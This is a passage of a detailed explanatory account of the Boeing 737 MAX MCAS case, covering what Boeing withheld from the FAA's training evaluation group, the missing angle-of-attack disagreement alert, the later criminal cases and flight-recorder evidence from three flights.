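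The evaluation group learned about MCAS at a briefing in June 2015, where Forkner and others said it could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, a manoeuvre airline pilots do not fly with passengers on board. On that description, leaving MCAS out of the manual was defensible. But the redesign widened its speed range from about Mach 0.6–0.8 to about Mach 0.2–0.8, which is nearly the aircraft's whole speed range in flight.

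The committee's staff could not determine whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent the email, though the timing looks damning. The Department of Justice did not include the email in the fraud it charged, which begins in November 2016. The omission may therefore have started with an honest request based on an outdated description.

Boeing says, correctly, that it told the FAA about the wider range, but it told only the staff who judged airworthiness. Nobody told the evaluation group, whose decision on training depended on it. The FAA's division into separate offices made this omission easier, though Boeing's technical pilots were responsible for keeping the group informed.

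### What the technical pilots learned in November 2016

In August 2016 the evaluation group provisionally set training at Level B, assuming Boeing would make no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. On 10 November Forkner warned colleagues about a possible change to another part of the flight controls. He wrote that telling regulators at that stage about a difference between the MAX and the NG would be "a huge threat" to the Level B decision.

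Five days later Forkner was flying a MAX simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He told a fellow technical pilot in an internal chat that it was "running rampant". The colleague said they would have to update the description of speed trim in the manual. Forkner wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them.

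The chat suggests that Boeing's engineers had redesigned MCAS without telling the people responsible for describing it to the evaluation group, and it shows that the colleague's first reaction was to correct the manual. But neither pilot went on to correct the group's understanding, which is harder to defend. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a senior engineer confirmed to Forkner at around that time that MCAS could act outside wind-up turns and suggested specialists who could tell him more. On 22 November Boeing returned the group's draft report with a deletion proposed by Forkner, who explained, "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope." He sent a similar reminder in January 2017. In July 2017 the group published a report that required Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

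In mid-2017, Lion Air considered simulator training for its MAX pilots, but Boeing staff talked the airline out of it, according to internal messages that Boeing released in January 2020. The training might not have helped with MCAS, since the instructors did not know about the system either.

### The disagreement alert that most aircraft lacked

Boeing also failed, this time by accident, to give pilots a working AOA DISAGREE alert on most MAX aircraft. On the 737 NG, this message appeared on the pilots' displays when the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing meant every MAX to have it, and the manuals described it as standard. But the display software showed the message only on aircraft with an angle-of-attack gauge, which was optional, and roughly four in five aircraft did not have one.

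In spring 2019, Boeing said its engineers had discovered the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, so Boeing decided to fix it in the next planned update of the display software, due in 2020. It kept delivering aircraft without a working alert and did not tell the FAA or airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing said its senior leaders also did not know about the error until after the crash.

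Boeing reasoned that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude and attitude, and do not need to know the angle of attack. The checklist for the alert did little more than warn crews that other readings might be wrong. This was reasonable for an older 737. But on the MAX, one bad vane could also trigger MCAS, so a disagreement between the vanes was more serious.

The review also gave little weight to mechanics. KNKT listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, because an earlier crew could have logged the message, which would have pointed mechanics towards a badly calibrated vane. The alert might have led someone to repair the aircraft before its last flight, although it would not have stopped MCAS.

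### Boeing's reasons and the pilots' reply

Boeing's first argument for leaving MCAS out of the manual was that pilots did not operate it. They could not switch it on or choose its settings, and in a normal career they would never meet the conditions Boeing designed it for. Modern aircraft have many control functions of this kind, which pilots experience only as the way the aircraft handles. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, made this point in April 2019 when he said that MCAS was embedded in the aircraft's handling, so pilots who trained on the MAX were also training on MCAS.

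Boeing argued that if MCAS malfunctioned, the crew would see the stabilizer moving when it should not, and that they already had a memorised checklist for that. This checklist, the runaway stabilizer procedure, works whatever the cause. Aviation handles many emergencies this way because a crew that first has to identify the faulty system may lose time it needs for flying. A separate MCAS checklist could have made matters worse by giving pilots two procedures to choose between.

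The last argument was that manuals can contain too much. Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing aimed to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft and to leave out system details that were of no use to them. Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice-president, said much the same to American Airlines pilots on 27 November 2018, in a meeting their union recorded. He also doubted that knowing about MCAS would have changed the outcome of the Lion Air flight. In January 2019 Boeing wrote to the FAA that its rationale for the omission "remains valid".

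Pilots' unions rejected this. The Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, told its members in November 2018 that they were seeing a description of MCAS for the first time. At the meeting with Sinnett, one pilot argued that a manual should first cover the things that could kill a crew. The Southwest Airlines Pilots Association objected that Boeing had not told its members about the system.

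Boeing's first argument was sound for the 2012 design, but the March 2016 redesign undermined it. The argument also covered only MCAS working as intended. A faulty vane could trigger the system in an ordinary climb, and the pilot would then have to do a lot in response.

The argument that the runaway checklist works whatever the cause is stronger, but it assumes that the crew would recognise a runaway. KNKT answered that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, which turns the same wheel in normal flight, though more slowly. MCAS also paused whenever a pilot used the trim switches, so it did not behave like a motor that runs continuously.

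The risk of overloading pilots is a reason to leave out a control law's gains and thresholds, but a weak reason to leave out any mention of the system. Boeing could have explained in a paragraph that a false angle-of-attack reading can make the stabilizer trim nose-down repeatedly, and that the cutout switches will stop it. Concern for pilots' attention is also hard to accept as the whole explanation, because the staff who wrote the 2013 notes were concerned about cost. Hamilton conceded in October 2019 that pilots wanted more information, and said that Boeing would add it to the manuals.

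### What pilots learned after Lion Air 610

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent MAX operators a bulletin for the flight crew operations manual. It warned that false angle-of-attack data could make the "pitch trim system" move the stabilizer nose-down for up to 10 seconds at a time in manual flight. Pilots could stop and reverse this with the trim switches, but the movement might restart five seconds after they released the switches. Boeing listed other likely signs, including a stick shaker on one side and airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed. It told crews to run the runaway stabilizer checklist and leave both cutout switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight.

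This information was useful and described MCAS quite well in practical terms, but Boeing did not name the system or explain its purpose. It also did not tell pilots that pulling back on the column would no longer stop the trim, or that the hand wheel could be very hard to turn. A note at the end said only that crews "can" use electric trim to relieve the column forces before moving the switches, which made this step optional even though it would leave the aircraft close to balance. In March 2019, the Ethiopian crew moved the switches while the stabilizer was still well out of trim.

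The bulletin listed the disagreement alert among the signs, but noted that it appeared only on aircraft with the optional gauge. Many airlines could have learned from that note that their aircraft lacked an alert described in their manuals.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that made similar instructions mandatory for US operators and gave them three days to add the text to their flight manuals. Like Boeing, the FAA did not mention MCAS, but it described the danger more bluntly, warning that repeated nose-down trim could make the aircraft difficult to control and might lead to impact with terrain. It also acknowledged that a high reading from a single sensor was enough to cause this repeated trim.

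Boeing first named MCAS to airlines generally on 10 November, in a message it later described as a response to operators' requests for more information. The message explained when MCAS would trim the nose down, at what rate and up to what limit, and how it would reset. It described the data source only as "sensors", so readers could not tell that MCAS used one vane at a time. Boeing also withheld the fact that its test pilot had responded slowly in the 2012 simulator session, which was directly relevant because the bulletin asked airline crews to do what the test pilot had not done in time.

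### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

In early December 2018 the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if Boeing never corrected MCAS. Its method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, multiplies the number of dangerous failures expected over a fleet's life by the chance that each one ends in a crash. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, made the analysis public at a hearing a year later. He said it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and respond correctly within 10 seconds.

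The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it judged that the directive would control the risk until Boeing finished the new software it was working on. The figure of 15 crashes covered several decades and thousands of aircraft that Boeing had not yet built, so the risk over a few months was much smaller. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they complete 144,000 aircraft-years, and 15 crashes works out to one in every 9,600. If 300 aircraft fly for the ten months that a correction might take, they complete 250 aircraft-years, and the chance of another crash in that time is about 1 in 40.

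These are round figures, not the FAA's, but they help explain how officials could see an estimate of 15 crashes and not ground the aircraft. The risk also depended heavily on the pilots. If one crew in 10 failed to respond in time, instead of one in 100, the chance of another crash within ten months would be nearly one in four. The FAA had little evidence for choosing between those rates, since few crews had faced the failure and Boeing had not shared its simulator result showing a slow response.

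The FAA also reviewed how it had certified MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a draft of the review dated 8 February 2019 found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no failure to comply with the rules. The agency never finished the draft. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, it grounded the MAX.

### The criminal cases

The Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, and filed an agreement the same day to defer the prosecution. FLYING put the settlement at $2.5 billion. In the attached statement of facts, Boeing admitted that two technical pilots had intentionally withheld MCAS's wider range from the evaluation group, partly to benefit the company. It also admitted that one of them misled the FAA again after the Lion Air crash by claiming he had not known about the change.

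This document goes further on concealment than any other, and Boeing promised not to contradict it in public. But it covers only what two Boeing pilots kept from one FAA office from November 2016 onwards, and contains no accusation that senior managers took part. It does not cover the hazard rating or the reliance on a single vane. Its text was also negotiated, and the two pilots, whose intentions it describes, were not parties to it.

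Forkner went on trial in March 2022 on four counts of wire fraud. Prosecutors relied heavily on his messages. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat. CBS News reported that the jury heard less than three days of testimony and acquitted him in under two hours. According to FLYING, one juror blamed poor communication by Boeing and the FAA more than deceit. Prosecutors charged nobody else at Boeing.

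The verdict means that prosecutors did not prove that Forkner committed fraud. The evaluation group still worked from a false description of MCAS. Boeing faced a different charge, so the acquittal does not formally conflict with the company's admission of responsibility for a deception. There is still some tension between the two, because Forkner was at the centre of that deception.

In December 2021, before Forkner's trial, families of those who died asked the court to set Boeing's agreement aside. They argued that they were crime victims, which federal law defines as people directly harmed by a crime. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled on 21 October 2022 that they were, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. His ruling went further than Boeing's admission because it tied the deception to the deaths, but he made it to decide the families' legal standing, without a trial. Boeing pleaded not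 guilty at an arraignment in January 2023, despite its admission two years earlier. The next month O'Connor refused to set the agreement aside.

In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Naoise Connolly Ryan and other relatives objected that the agreed facts were a "limited recitation", and in July they filed a *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) that added many more. O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December for reasons unrelated to those facts, so Boeing was never convicted.

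In a May 2025 non-prosecution agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice repeated that Boeing, through its employees, had deceived the evaluation group about MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He found the families' arguments compelling but concluded that case law did not allow him to refuse the dismissal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

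The families appealed and lost. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), decided on 31 March, three judges held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement and that the dispute over the 2021 one was moot. They also held that they lacked jurisdiction to decide whether the dismissal served the public interest. In recounting the background, they wrote that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS had caused the crashes, but the appeal did not depend on that and they heard no evidence about it. The families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling let companies escape through a "mootness" loophole (Chiem 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused in May (Curley 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The usual 90 days to petition the US Supreme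 Court, the only court left, ran out in August 2026 with no public sign of a petition, and in late 2026 the dismissal still stands.

All of these cases concerned what Boeing told a regulator, but the Southwest pilots' union has brought a civil suit over what the company told pilots. The union claims that Boeing gave false assurances about the MAX's safety while the union was negotiating a contract. The Texas Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to Law360's *The Boeing Company, Petitioner v. Southwest Airline Pilots Association*.

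## What the flight recorders show three crews did

Investigators have documented false MCAS activations on three airline flights. Lion Air 043 flew from Denpasar, Bali, to Jakarta late on 28 October 2018 and landed safely. The same aircraft took off the next morning as Lion Air 610 and crashed. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed a little over four months later, after Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions for this kind of failure.

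An airliner carries one recorder for flight data, such as airspeed, stabilizer position and the force on the control columns, and another for cockpit sound. The data recorder from Lion Air 610 still held data from the aircraft's previous 18 flights, so KNKT had measurements for both Lion Air crews. KNKT's account of the earlier flight combines these measurements with what the crew remembered. For the two accident flights, investigators had both flight data and recordings of the pilots' voices.

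### Lion Air 043

The airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's side had been failing on and off for two days, and a mechanic in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The mechanic told the captain about the repair, and the captain mentioned it in his preflight briefing. An off-duty first officer qualified on the MAX was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat.

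The left stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and ran until landing, about 96 minutes later. The crew also got an alert that the two airspeed readings disagreed. The captain held the nose at 15 degrees and kept takeoff thrust. He then gave control to the first officer, called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, and confirmed against the standby instrument that his display was the faulty one.

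The crew retracted the flaps at about 1,700 feet and flew on autopilot for about a minute. MCAS began to act after the autopilot disconnected. KNKT found that the crew pulled back on the column within two or three seconds. KNKT attributes this reaction to the captain in one place, though by its own account he seems to have already handed over control.

The captain was looking down for the checklist book when the third pilot told him that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to raise the nose, and the first officer answered that the column was heavy. The captain told him to re-trim, then noticed the stabilizer moving nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After the third time this happened, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold.

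The captain decided that this was a runaway stabilizer and moved the cutout switches. According to KNKT, the crew had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, while MCAS activated repeatedly. A few minutes later the captain put the switches back to normal, and the nose-down trim resumed almost at once. Whether or not he meant this as a test, it showed him that the electric trim was causing the problem. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

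The captain had made an urgency call to controllers before he used the switches. Once the aircraft was under control, he worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude readings and a runaway stabilizer. None of them included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, and he continued to Jakarta, although the third pilot had asked about turning back. He gave the third pilot several jobs, including watching the flight path, listening to controllers and making sure nobody skipped a checklist item. He later told investigators that the noise of the stick shaker had made communication difficult and that he had felt panic and mental pressure.

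In the maintenance log, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the elevator feel system. He did not mention the runaway, the cutout switches or the stick shaker, which he thought the other faults had caused. The crew returned the switches to their normal position after landing, so the next mechanic could not see that they had been used. The mechanic followed the troubleshooting steps for the altitude alert, flushed part of the left air data system and released the aircraft. Neither those steps nor the steps for the airspeed alert included checking the angle-of-attack reading.

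The captain told the airline slightly more in a separate online safety report. He wrote that the speed trim system had been running "to the wrong direction" and that he suspected the difference in airspeeds was the cause. His remedy had worked, but he attributed the problem to a system he knew from the manual instead of to MCAS. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged his report at about 8:30 the next morning, some two hours after Lion Air 610 crashed.

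### Lion Air 610

The captain flew the aircraft on takeoff. He had told the first officer that he had flu, and the first officer had said that the airline called at 4 a.m. to change his schedule. On the voice recording, the pilots do not discuss the faults in the maintenance log.

The left stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted, and within 40 seconds the first officer had called out that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. He asked controllers what altitude their radar showed. Their answer could not show which altimeter was right, because the radar displays the altitude that the aircraft transmits. About a minute after takeoff the captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer did not respond. Soon afterwards the captain asked him to take control, and he replied, "standby".

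The first officer suggested retracting the flaps and the captain agreed. As soon as the flaps were fully up, less than two minutes after takeoff, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 10 seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain pulled on the column in under two seconds, but he did not use the electric trim until the stabilizer had stopped moving. The aircraft lost about 600 feet, descending at up to 3,570 feet a minute.

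The captain then called for the flaps to be extended again to their first position. MCAS could not act with the flaps extended, and they stayed out for almost three minutes while the aircraft climbed to about 5,000 feet. The flaps then came up again, though nobody mentions them on the voice recording, and MCAS resumed when they were fully retracted.

KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands between then and the crash, less than six and a half minutes later. Its chronology lists 21 of them before the captain handed over control. Each time, he or occasionally the first officer trimmed the nose back up. MCAS ran for one to seven seconds, about 4.6 on average, before the crew stopped it. The durations in the chronology add up to roughly two minutes of nose-up trim by the crew and a little over a minute and a half of nose-down trim by MCAS.

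This was enough to bring the stabilizer back above 5 units after most activations. The captain could not hold a steady altitude, but he kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He was roughly following one of the remedies that KNKT later listed, which was to trim back to neutral after each activation, and it worked for as long as he continued.

Meanwhile the first officer was looking for a checklist. He first read out the warning for the elevator feel system, and the captain corrected him, saying "airspeed unreliable". The first officer then said he could not find that checklist, and later that "there is no airspeed unreliable". He found it on page 10.1, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the captain's first request and 10 seconds before MCAS resumed.

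The checklist did not lead the crew to the fault. They were supposed to compare airspeed indicators once the aircraft was in trim and stable, but it never was. They were also supposed to distrust any indicator that differed by more than 20 knots from a printed table, but the readings on the two sides differed by only about 15 knots. Nineteen seconds before the captain asked him to take over flying, the first officer was still working out speeds from the aircraft's weight.

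Other tasks interrupted both pilots. They had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency, and controllers then gave them eight heading changes. The captain also asked a flight attendant to fetch a Lion Air engineer travelling in the cabin, and then asked someone in the cockpit to look at what was happening.

At 6:30 a.m. local time, 10 minutes into the flight, the captain asked the first officer to take over for a while. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units when MCAS next activated. The captain did not mention the repeated nose-down trim or how much he had been trimming against it. He then radioed, using the wrong flight number, to ask for clear airspace 3,000 feet above and below. The next table shows the stabilizer's position from the moment the first officer said that he had control.

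| Seconds after handover | MCAS trims nose-down for | First officer then trims nose-up for | Lowest stabilizer position | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | not stated |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |
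| 59 | until the recording ends | none | near 0 | not stated |

In that minute the first officer trimmed nose-up for a total of 10 seconds, and MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24. The pull on the column peaked at 103 pounds, and the aircraft kept descending. The first officer told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller, answered, "it's ok". The data recording stopped 18 seconds later. The stabilizer had moved in response to every command, so the trim motor had power throughout and nobody had used the cutout switches.

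### Ethiopian 302

Of the three crews, only the Ethiopian 302 pilots flew after instructions for this failure had been issued. Their airline had received Boeing's bulletin, and its maintenance records show that it revised the flight manual on 8 November 2018 to comply with the FAA directive. The captain, 29, had 8,122 flying hours, including 103 on the MAX. His last simulator check was on 1 October, four weeks before the Lion Air crash. The first officer, 25, had 361 hours and had qualified on the 737 in December, five weeks after the directive.

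Both angle-of-attack vanes worked normally on the runway. Just after liftoff, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees within a second, while the right one stayed near 15. The left stick shaker started, and the captain's airspeed and altitude displays began to show values that were too low. The recording ended exactly five minutes later.

The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot, and each time a disconnect warning sounded. A third attempt succeeded at about 1,000 feet above the ground, and the autopilot stayed on for 32 seconds. It relied on the faulty left-hand data. A computer had used that data to calculate a minimum safe speed higher than the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. While it was engaged, the captain ordered the flaps up.

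The autopilot disconnected itself because the aircraft was not climbing as commanded, and four seconds later the flaps finished retracting. MCAS could operate only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, so it now started at once. It ran for its full nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. By the end, the captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force while telling the first officer to report a flight control problem and ask to stay on the runway heading.

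Five seconds after the movement stopped, the captain trimmed nose-up for about two seconds. This brought the stabilizer to 2.3 units, reversing 0.2 of the 2.5 units that MCAS had moved it nose-down. MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch. An automated voice warned the pilots not to sink, and the captain asked the first officer to trim with him. MCAS had run for about seven seconds when a nine-second nose-up input stopped it and returned the stabilizer to 2.3 units. Undoing the movement took longer than making it because MCAS trimmed at the faster rate that the 737 otherwise uses with the flaps extended.

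The first officer then asked twice, "Stab trim cut-out?", and the captain told him to do it. According to EAIB, they most likely moved the switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. The aircraft was then flying at 332 knots, about 1,500 feet above the airfield, with the stabilizer at half its original 4.6 units. A third MCAS command five seconds later did not move the stabilizer.

For the next two and a half minutes the pilots held the nose up by pulling with a force of 80 to 110 pounds, averaging 94. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did, and the captain repeatedly asked the first officer to pull with him. They still climbed nearly 5,000 feet, ending close to the 14,000 feet above sea level that the captain had requested, although his altimeter was reading about 1,250 feet too low.

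The engines stayed near their takeoff setting, at about 94 per cent of rated fan speed. The automatic throttle had stopped receiving valid commands because the left and right airspeeds differed too much. There was no alert, and the only sign on the pilots' displays was that the throttle mode still read "ARM" when it would normally have changed to "N1".

About 40 seconds after the pilots cut the power, the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The overspeed warning started and continued until the end of the flight. Both pilots remarked on the speed, which settled between 360 and 375 knots on the first officer's side.

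The captain then asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it manually. A click on the recording resembles the sound of the handle folding out of the trim wheel. About five seconds later, the first officer said manual trim was not working either. The captain told him to keep pulling, and neither pilot mentioned the wheel again.

The Ethiopian Airlines pilots asked to return to Addis Ababa and began a right turn. When the captain asked about the caution lights, the first officer reported an anti-ice warning. Less than a minute before the crash, both pilots said "Left alpha vane", another name for the left angle-of-attack vane, which had failed. Because the light belonged to the anti-ice group, they may only have been reading out a fault in the vane's heating.

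The captain said that pulling back together was not enough, and then, "Put them up". The recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. Three seconds later the crew tried the autopilot again, without success, and made two short nose-up trim inputs, which confirm that the electric trim had power. This was about 32 seconds before the recording ended. The stabilizer was still at 2.3 units.

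MCAS activated for the last time about 10 seconds after the power came back, five seconds after the second of those inputs. It ran for five seconds and moved the stabilizer to 1 unit. As it was finishing, the pilots' combined pull eased from 100 pounds to 78 over three and a half seconds, and the nose fell from half a degree above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it. The pilots pulled harder again, but the dive steepened to more than 40 degrees and the speed reached 500 knots.

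### Gaps in the recordings

The data recorder had no dedicated channel for the cutout switches or for MCAS. EAIB inferred the switch positions from two other signals. The pilots' electric trim commands were recorded only while both switches were at normal, but the flight control computer's trim commands were always recorded. If the computer commanded a movement and the stabilizer stayed still, at least one switch was at CUTOUT. The inference is strong, but it dates the change only to within a few seconds.

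Investigators identified MCAS activations by checking the flight data against the system's known operating conditions, trim rate and reset delay, but this method can produce errors. KNKT states that the captain of Lion Air 610 answered the second MCAS activation with electric trim after eight seconds. The only movement in its chronology that fits this description happened with the flaps out, when MCAS should have been inactive, so the ordinary speed trim system may have caused it. This problem does not affect the finding that he took about 10 seconds to trim against the first activation.

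The recorders also did not capture every alert. On the Lion Air aircraft's earlier flights, KNKT had to infer from corrupted airspeed data that warning flags would have replaced the captain's readings. On Ethiopian 302, the left and right airspeeds differed by more than 20 knots and the altitudes by several hundred feet. The airspeed disagreement message should appear after five seconds at a difference of 5 knots, and the altitude message after five seconds at 200 feet. Neither pilot mentioned these messages, and EAIB's chronology does not list them. The pilots may have seen them and said nothing, or missed them, or the messages may never have appeared. The data can also miss brief faults, because a value sampled once a second can be invalid for up to six seconds without the recording showing it.

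Published figures for the same flight sometimes conflict. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020) gives a column force of up to 180 pounds in the final dive and describes it as recorded. The summary of the 2022 final report gives 110 pounds and describes it as calculated, but that report's detailed history of the flight still gives 180. The lower figure looks like a deliberate correction that the investigators didn't make throughout the report, though it could also be a new error. Both reports show that the pilots were pulling very hard and that the nose kept dropping.

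The pilots' intentions are the hardest thing to determine. When the captain of Lion Air 610 called for the flaps during the first dive, he may have suspected that retracting them had caused it. He may also have been responding to the stick shaker, since extending the flaps gives a slow aircraft more lift. Nobody explained why the flaps came up again. If he had connected the dive to the retraction, he would have had good reason to leave them out, so the unexplained retraction is slight evidence that he had not.

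His silence at the handover is just as hard to explain. KNKT considered that he might not have realised how much he was trimming, might have been too busy to explain, or might have expected the first officer to notice the need to trim without being told, but it could not determine which.

The pilots of Ethiopian 302 spoke a mixture of English and Amharic, and some of what they said is in doubt. In EAIB's narrative, the captain says "cut it" during the second MCAS activation. EAIB's transcript doesn't include that remark, but at about the same moment it has an Amharic phrase translated as "Do it like this". If the captain did say "cut it", he may have thought of the cutout switches about 10 seconds before the first officer suggested them. If the transcript is right, the idea appears to have come from the first officer.

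Neither pilot gave a reason aloud for restoring power to the trim motor. The captain may have wanted the autopilot to use it, since he asked for the autopilot two seconds after he said "Put them up". Or he may have wanted to trim with the switch on the control wheel, since the hand wheel had not worked and his strength was running out. The two short trim inputs fit either explanation.

### What the comparison can show

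| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Left vane about 21 degrees above the right from takeoff | Same vane and same error | Left vane up to 59 degrees above the right, starting just after liftoff |
| Main alerts | Left stick shaker; airspeed and altitude disagreement; feel system light | The same, with terrain and overspeed warnings at the end | Left stick shaker; anti-ice caution; "don't sink"; overspeed |
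| First reaction to MCAS | Pull on the column within 2 to 3 seconds | Pull on the column in under 2 seconds | Pull on the column, reaching about 90 pounds within 9 seconds |
| First electric trim | After the first pull, then repeatedly | After about 10 seconds, for 5 seconds | After about 14 seconds, for 2 seconds |
| Cutout switches | Used after 3 minutes 40 seconds; power restored briefly, then cut for good | Not used | Used after 38 seconds; power restored about two and a half minutes later |
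| What the crew knew | Nothing of MCAS; aware of the new left sensor | Nothing of MCAS; no recorded talk of earlier faults | Airline had the bulletin and directive; neither pilot mentioned them on the recording |
| Outcome | Landed at Jakarta | Crashed after about 11 minutes | Crashed after about 6 minutes |

The recorders show that all three crews pulled back on the control column when the nose dropped, and that the crews on the two accident flights did not use the electric trim until much later. This order is understandable, because a pilot feels the nose drop and the column grow heavy before having any reason to suspect the stabilizer. None of the crews treated the first MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer while it was happening.

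The effect of knowing about MCAS is much harder to isolate. The two Lion Air crews faced the same fault in the same aircraft, and neither had heard of the system. The crew of Lion Air 043 still landed, so not knowing about MCAS did not make a crash inevitable. But that crew had some advantages. They knew that the left sensor was new, the pilot with the good instruments was flying early on, and a third pilot could watch the aircraft while the captain looked for a checklist.

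The third pilot noticed the dive, but by KNKT's account the captain noticed the pattern in the trim and chose the cutout switches. He could do so partly because he was not flying. On Lion Air 610 the captain was busy holding the aircraft level and the first officer was reading, so nobody was free to watch the trim wheel. With only one flight of each kind, we cannot tell how much the third pilot's presence mattered and how much it mattered that the captain was free to watch the trim.

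The crew of Ethiopian 302 used the cutout switches in about a sixth of the time that the crew of Lion Air 043 had needed, despite a larger sensor error and a much less experienced first officer. This suggests that access to the bulletin's instructions helped them recognise the failure, even though they still crashed. But the runaway stabilizer checklist was older than the bulletin and used the same switches, so the first officer could have suggested them without having read about the Lion Air crash. Neither pilot said "MCAS" or "runaway" on the recording.

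The crew had access to the bulletin, but it had gaps, and having it was far from knowing how MCAS worked. The flight therefore shows, at most, that the instructions the airline had received were not enough to save this crew in these conditions. It does not show what a crew would have done with fuller instructions or after practising the failure in a simulator.

One landing in three flights is also an unreliable guide to how often crews would cope, and it probably understates their success because safe landings are easier to overlook than crashes. Investigators reconstructed Lion Air 043 only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight with the data still on board. The captain of Flight 043 had reported a speed trim fault and disagreeing instruments, and the airline had not treated the event as a serious incident. If a mechanic in Jakarta had replaced the sensor that night, the flight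 would probably have remained an entry in a maintenance log. Other crews may have dealt with a false activation and described it in similar terms.

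## How the accident investigators judged the pilots and the assumptions

Investigators in Indonesia, Ethiopia, the United States and France disagreed about how much the pilots' actions mattered. Indonesia's KNKT included the crew's performance among nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air 610 crash. Ethiopia's EAIB named MCAS as the cause of the Ethiopian crash and left the pilots out of its list of factors, and the US and French investigators publicly objected. None of the four defended Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

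Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. KNKT therefore defined a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. A pilot's action can meet that definition even if most pilots would have done the same. News coverage often described the investigators' findings as blame. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), for example, reported that Ethiopia had laid the blame solely on Boeing.

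### Agreement about the assumptions

KNKT's list of contributing factors, published in October 2019, begins with the assumptions. KNKT wrote that they were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". A design that relied on one sensor had seemed acceptable because of these assumptions and because Boeing had not fully reviewed what a crew would see and hear. KNKT also listed the lack of guidance on MCAS, the missing disagreement alert, a repair shop's faulty calibration of the replacement sensor, and doubts about whether the mechanic in Denpasar had tested it properly. The last two factors were the incomplete log entry after Lion Air 043 and how the crew of Lion Air 610 handled the alerts, the repeated trim and the radio calls.

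KNKT listed the factors in chronological order and stated that the order did not show how much each had contributed. But when the report came out, its chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said that "everything points back to the manufacturer" and to how MCAS was approved, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*.

The NTSB had explained a month earlier why it thought the assumptions had failed. The false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off several other alerts, which competed with the moving stabilizer for the pilots' attention. FAA rules require alerts to help a crew identify the problem and choose an action, even when several appear together. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how the combination would affect pilots.

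It compared the two crashes with the loss of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed probes. French investigators found that the cockpit's failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the blockage or find the right procedure.

The NTSB applied its finding to all three MAX flights, including Lion Air 043, which landed. That crew did not run the runaway stabilizer checklist at once, so their landing does little to support Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond immediately.

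The evidence that the alerts caused the delay was indirect. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and earlier research on emergencies, and it reported no experiment comparing crews with and without the extra alerts. Its 2019 findings also neither clear nor fault the pilots. When the NTSB released the report, it said that the report "does not analyze the actions of the pilots".

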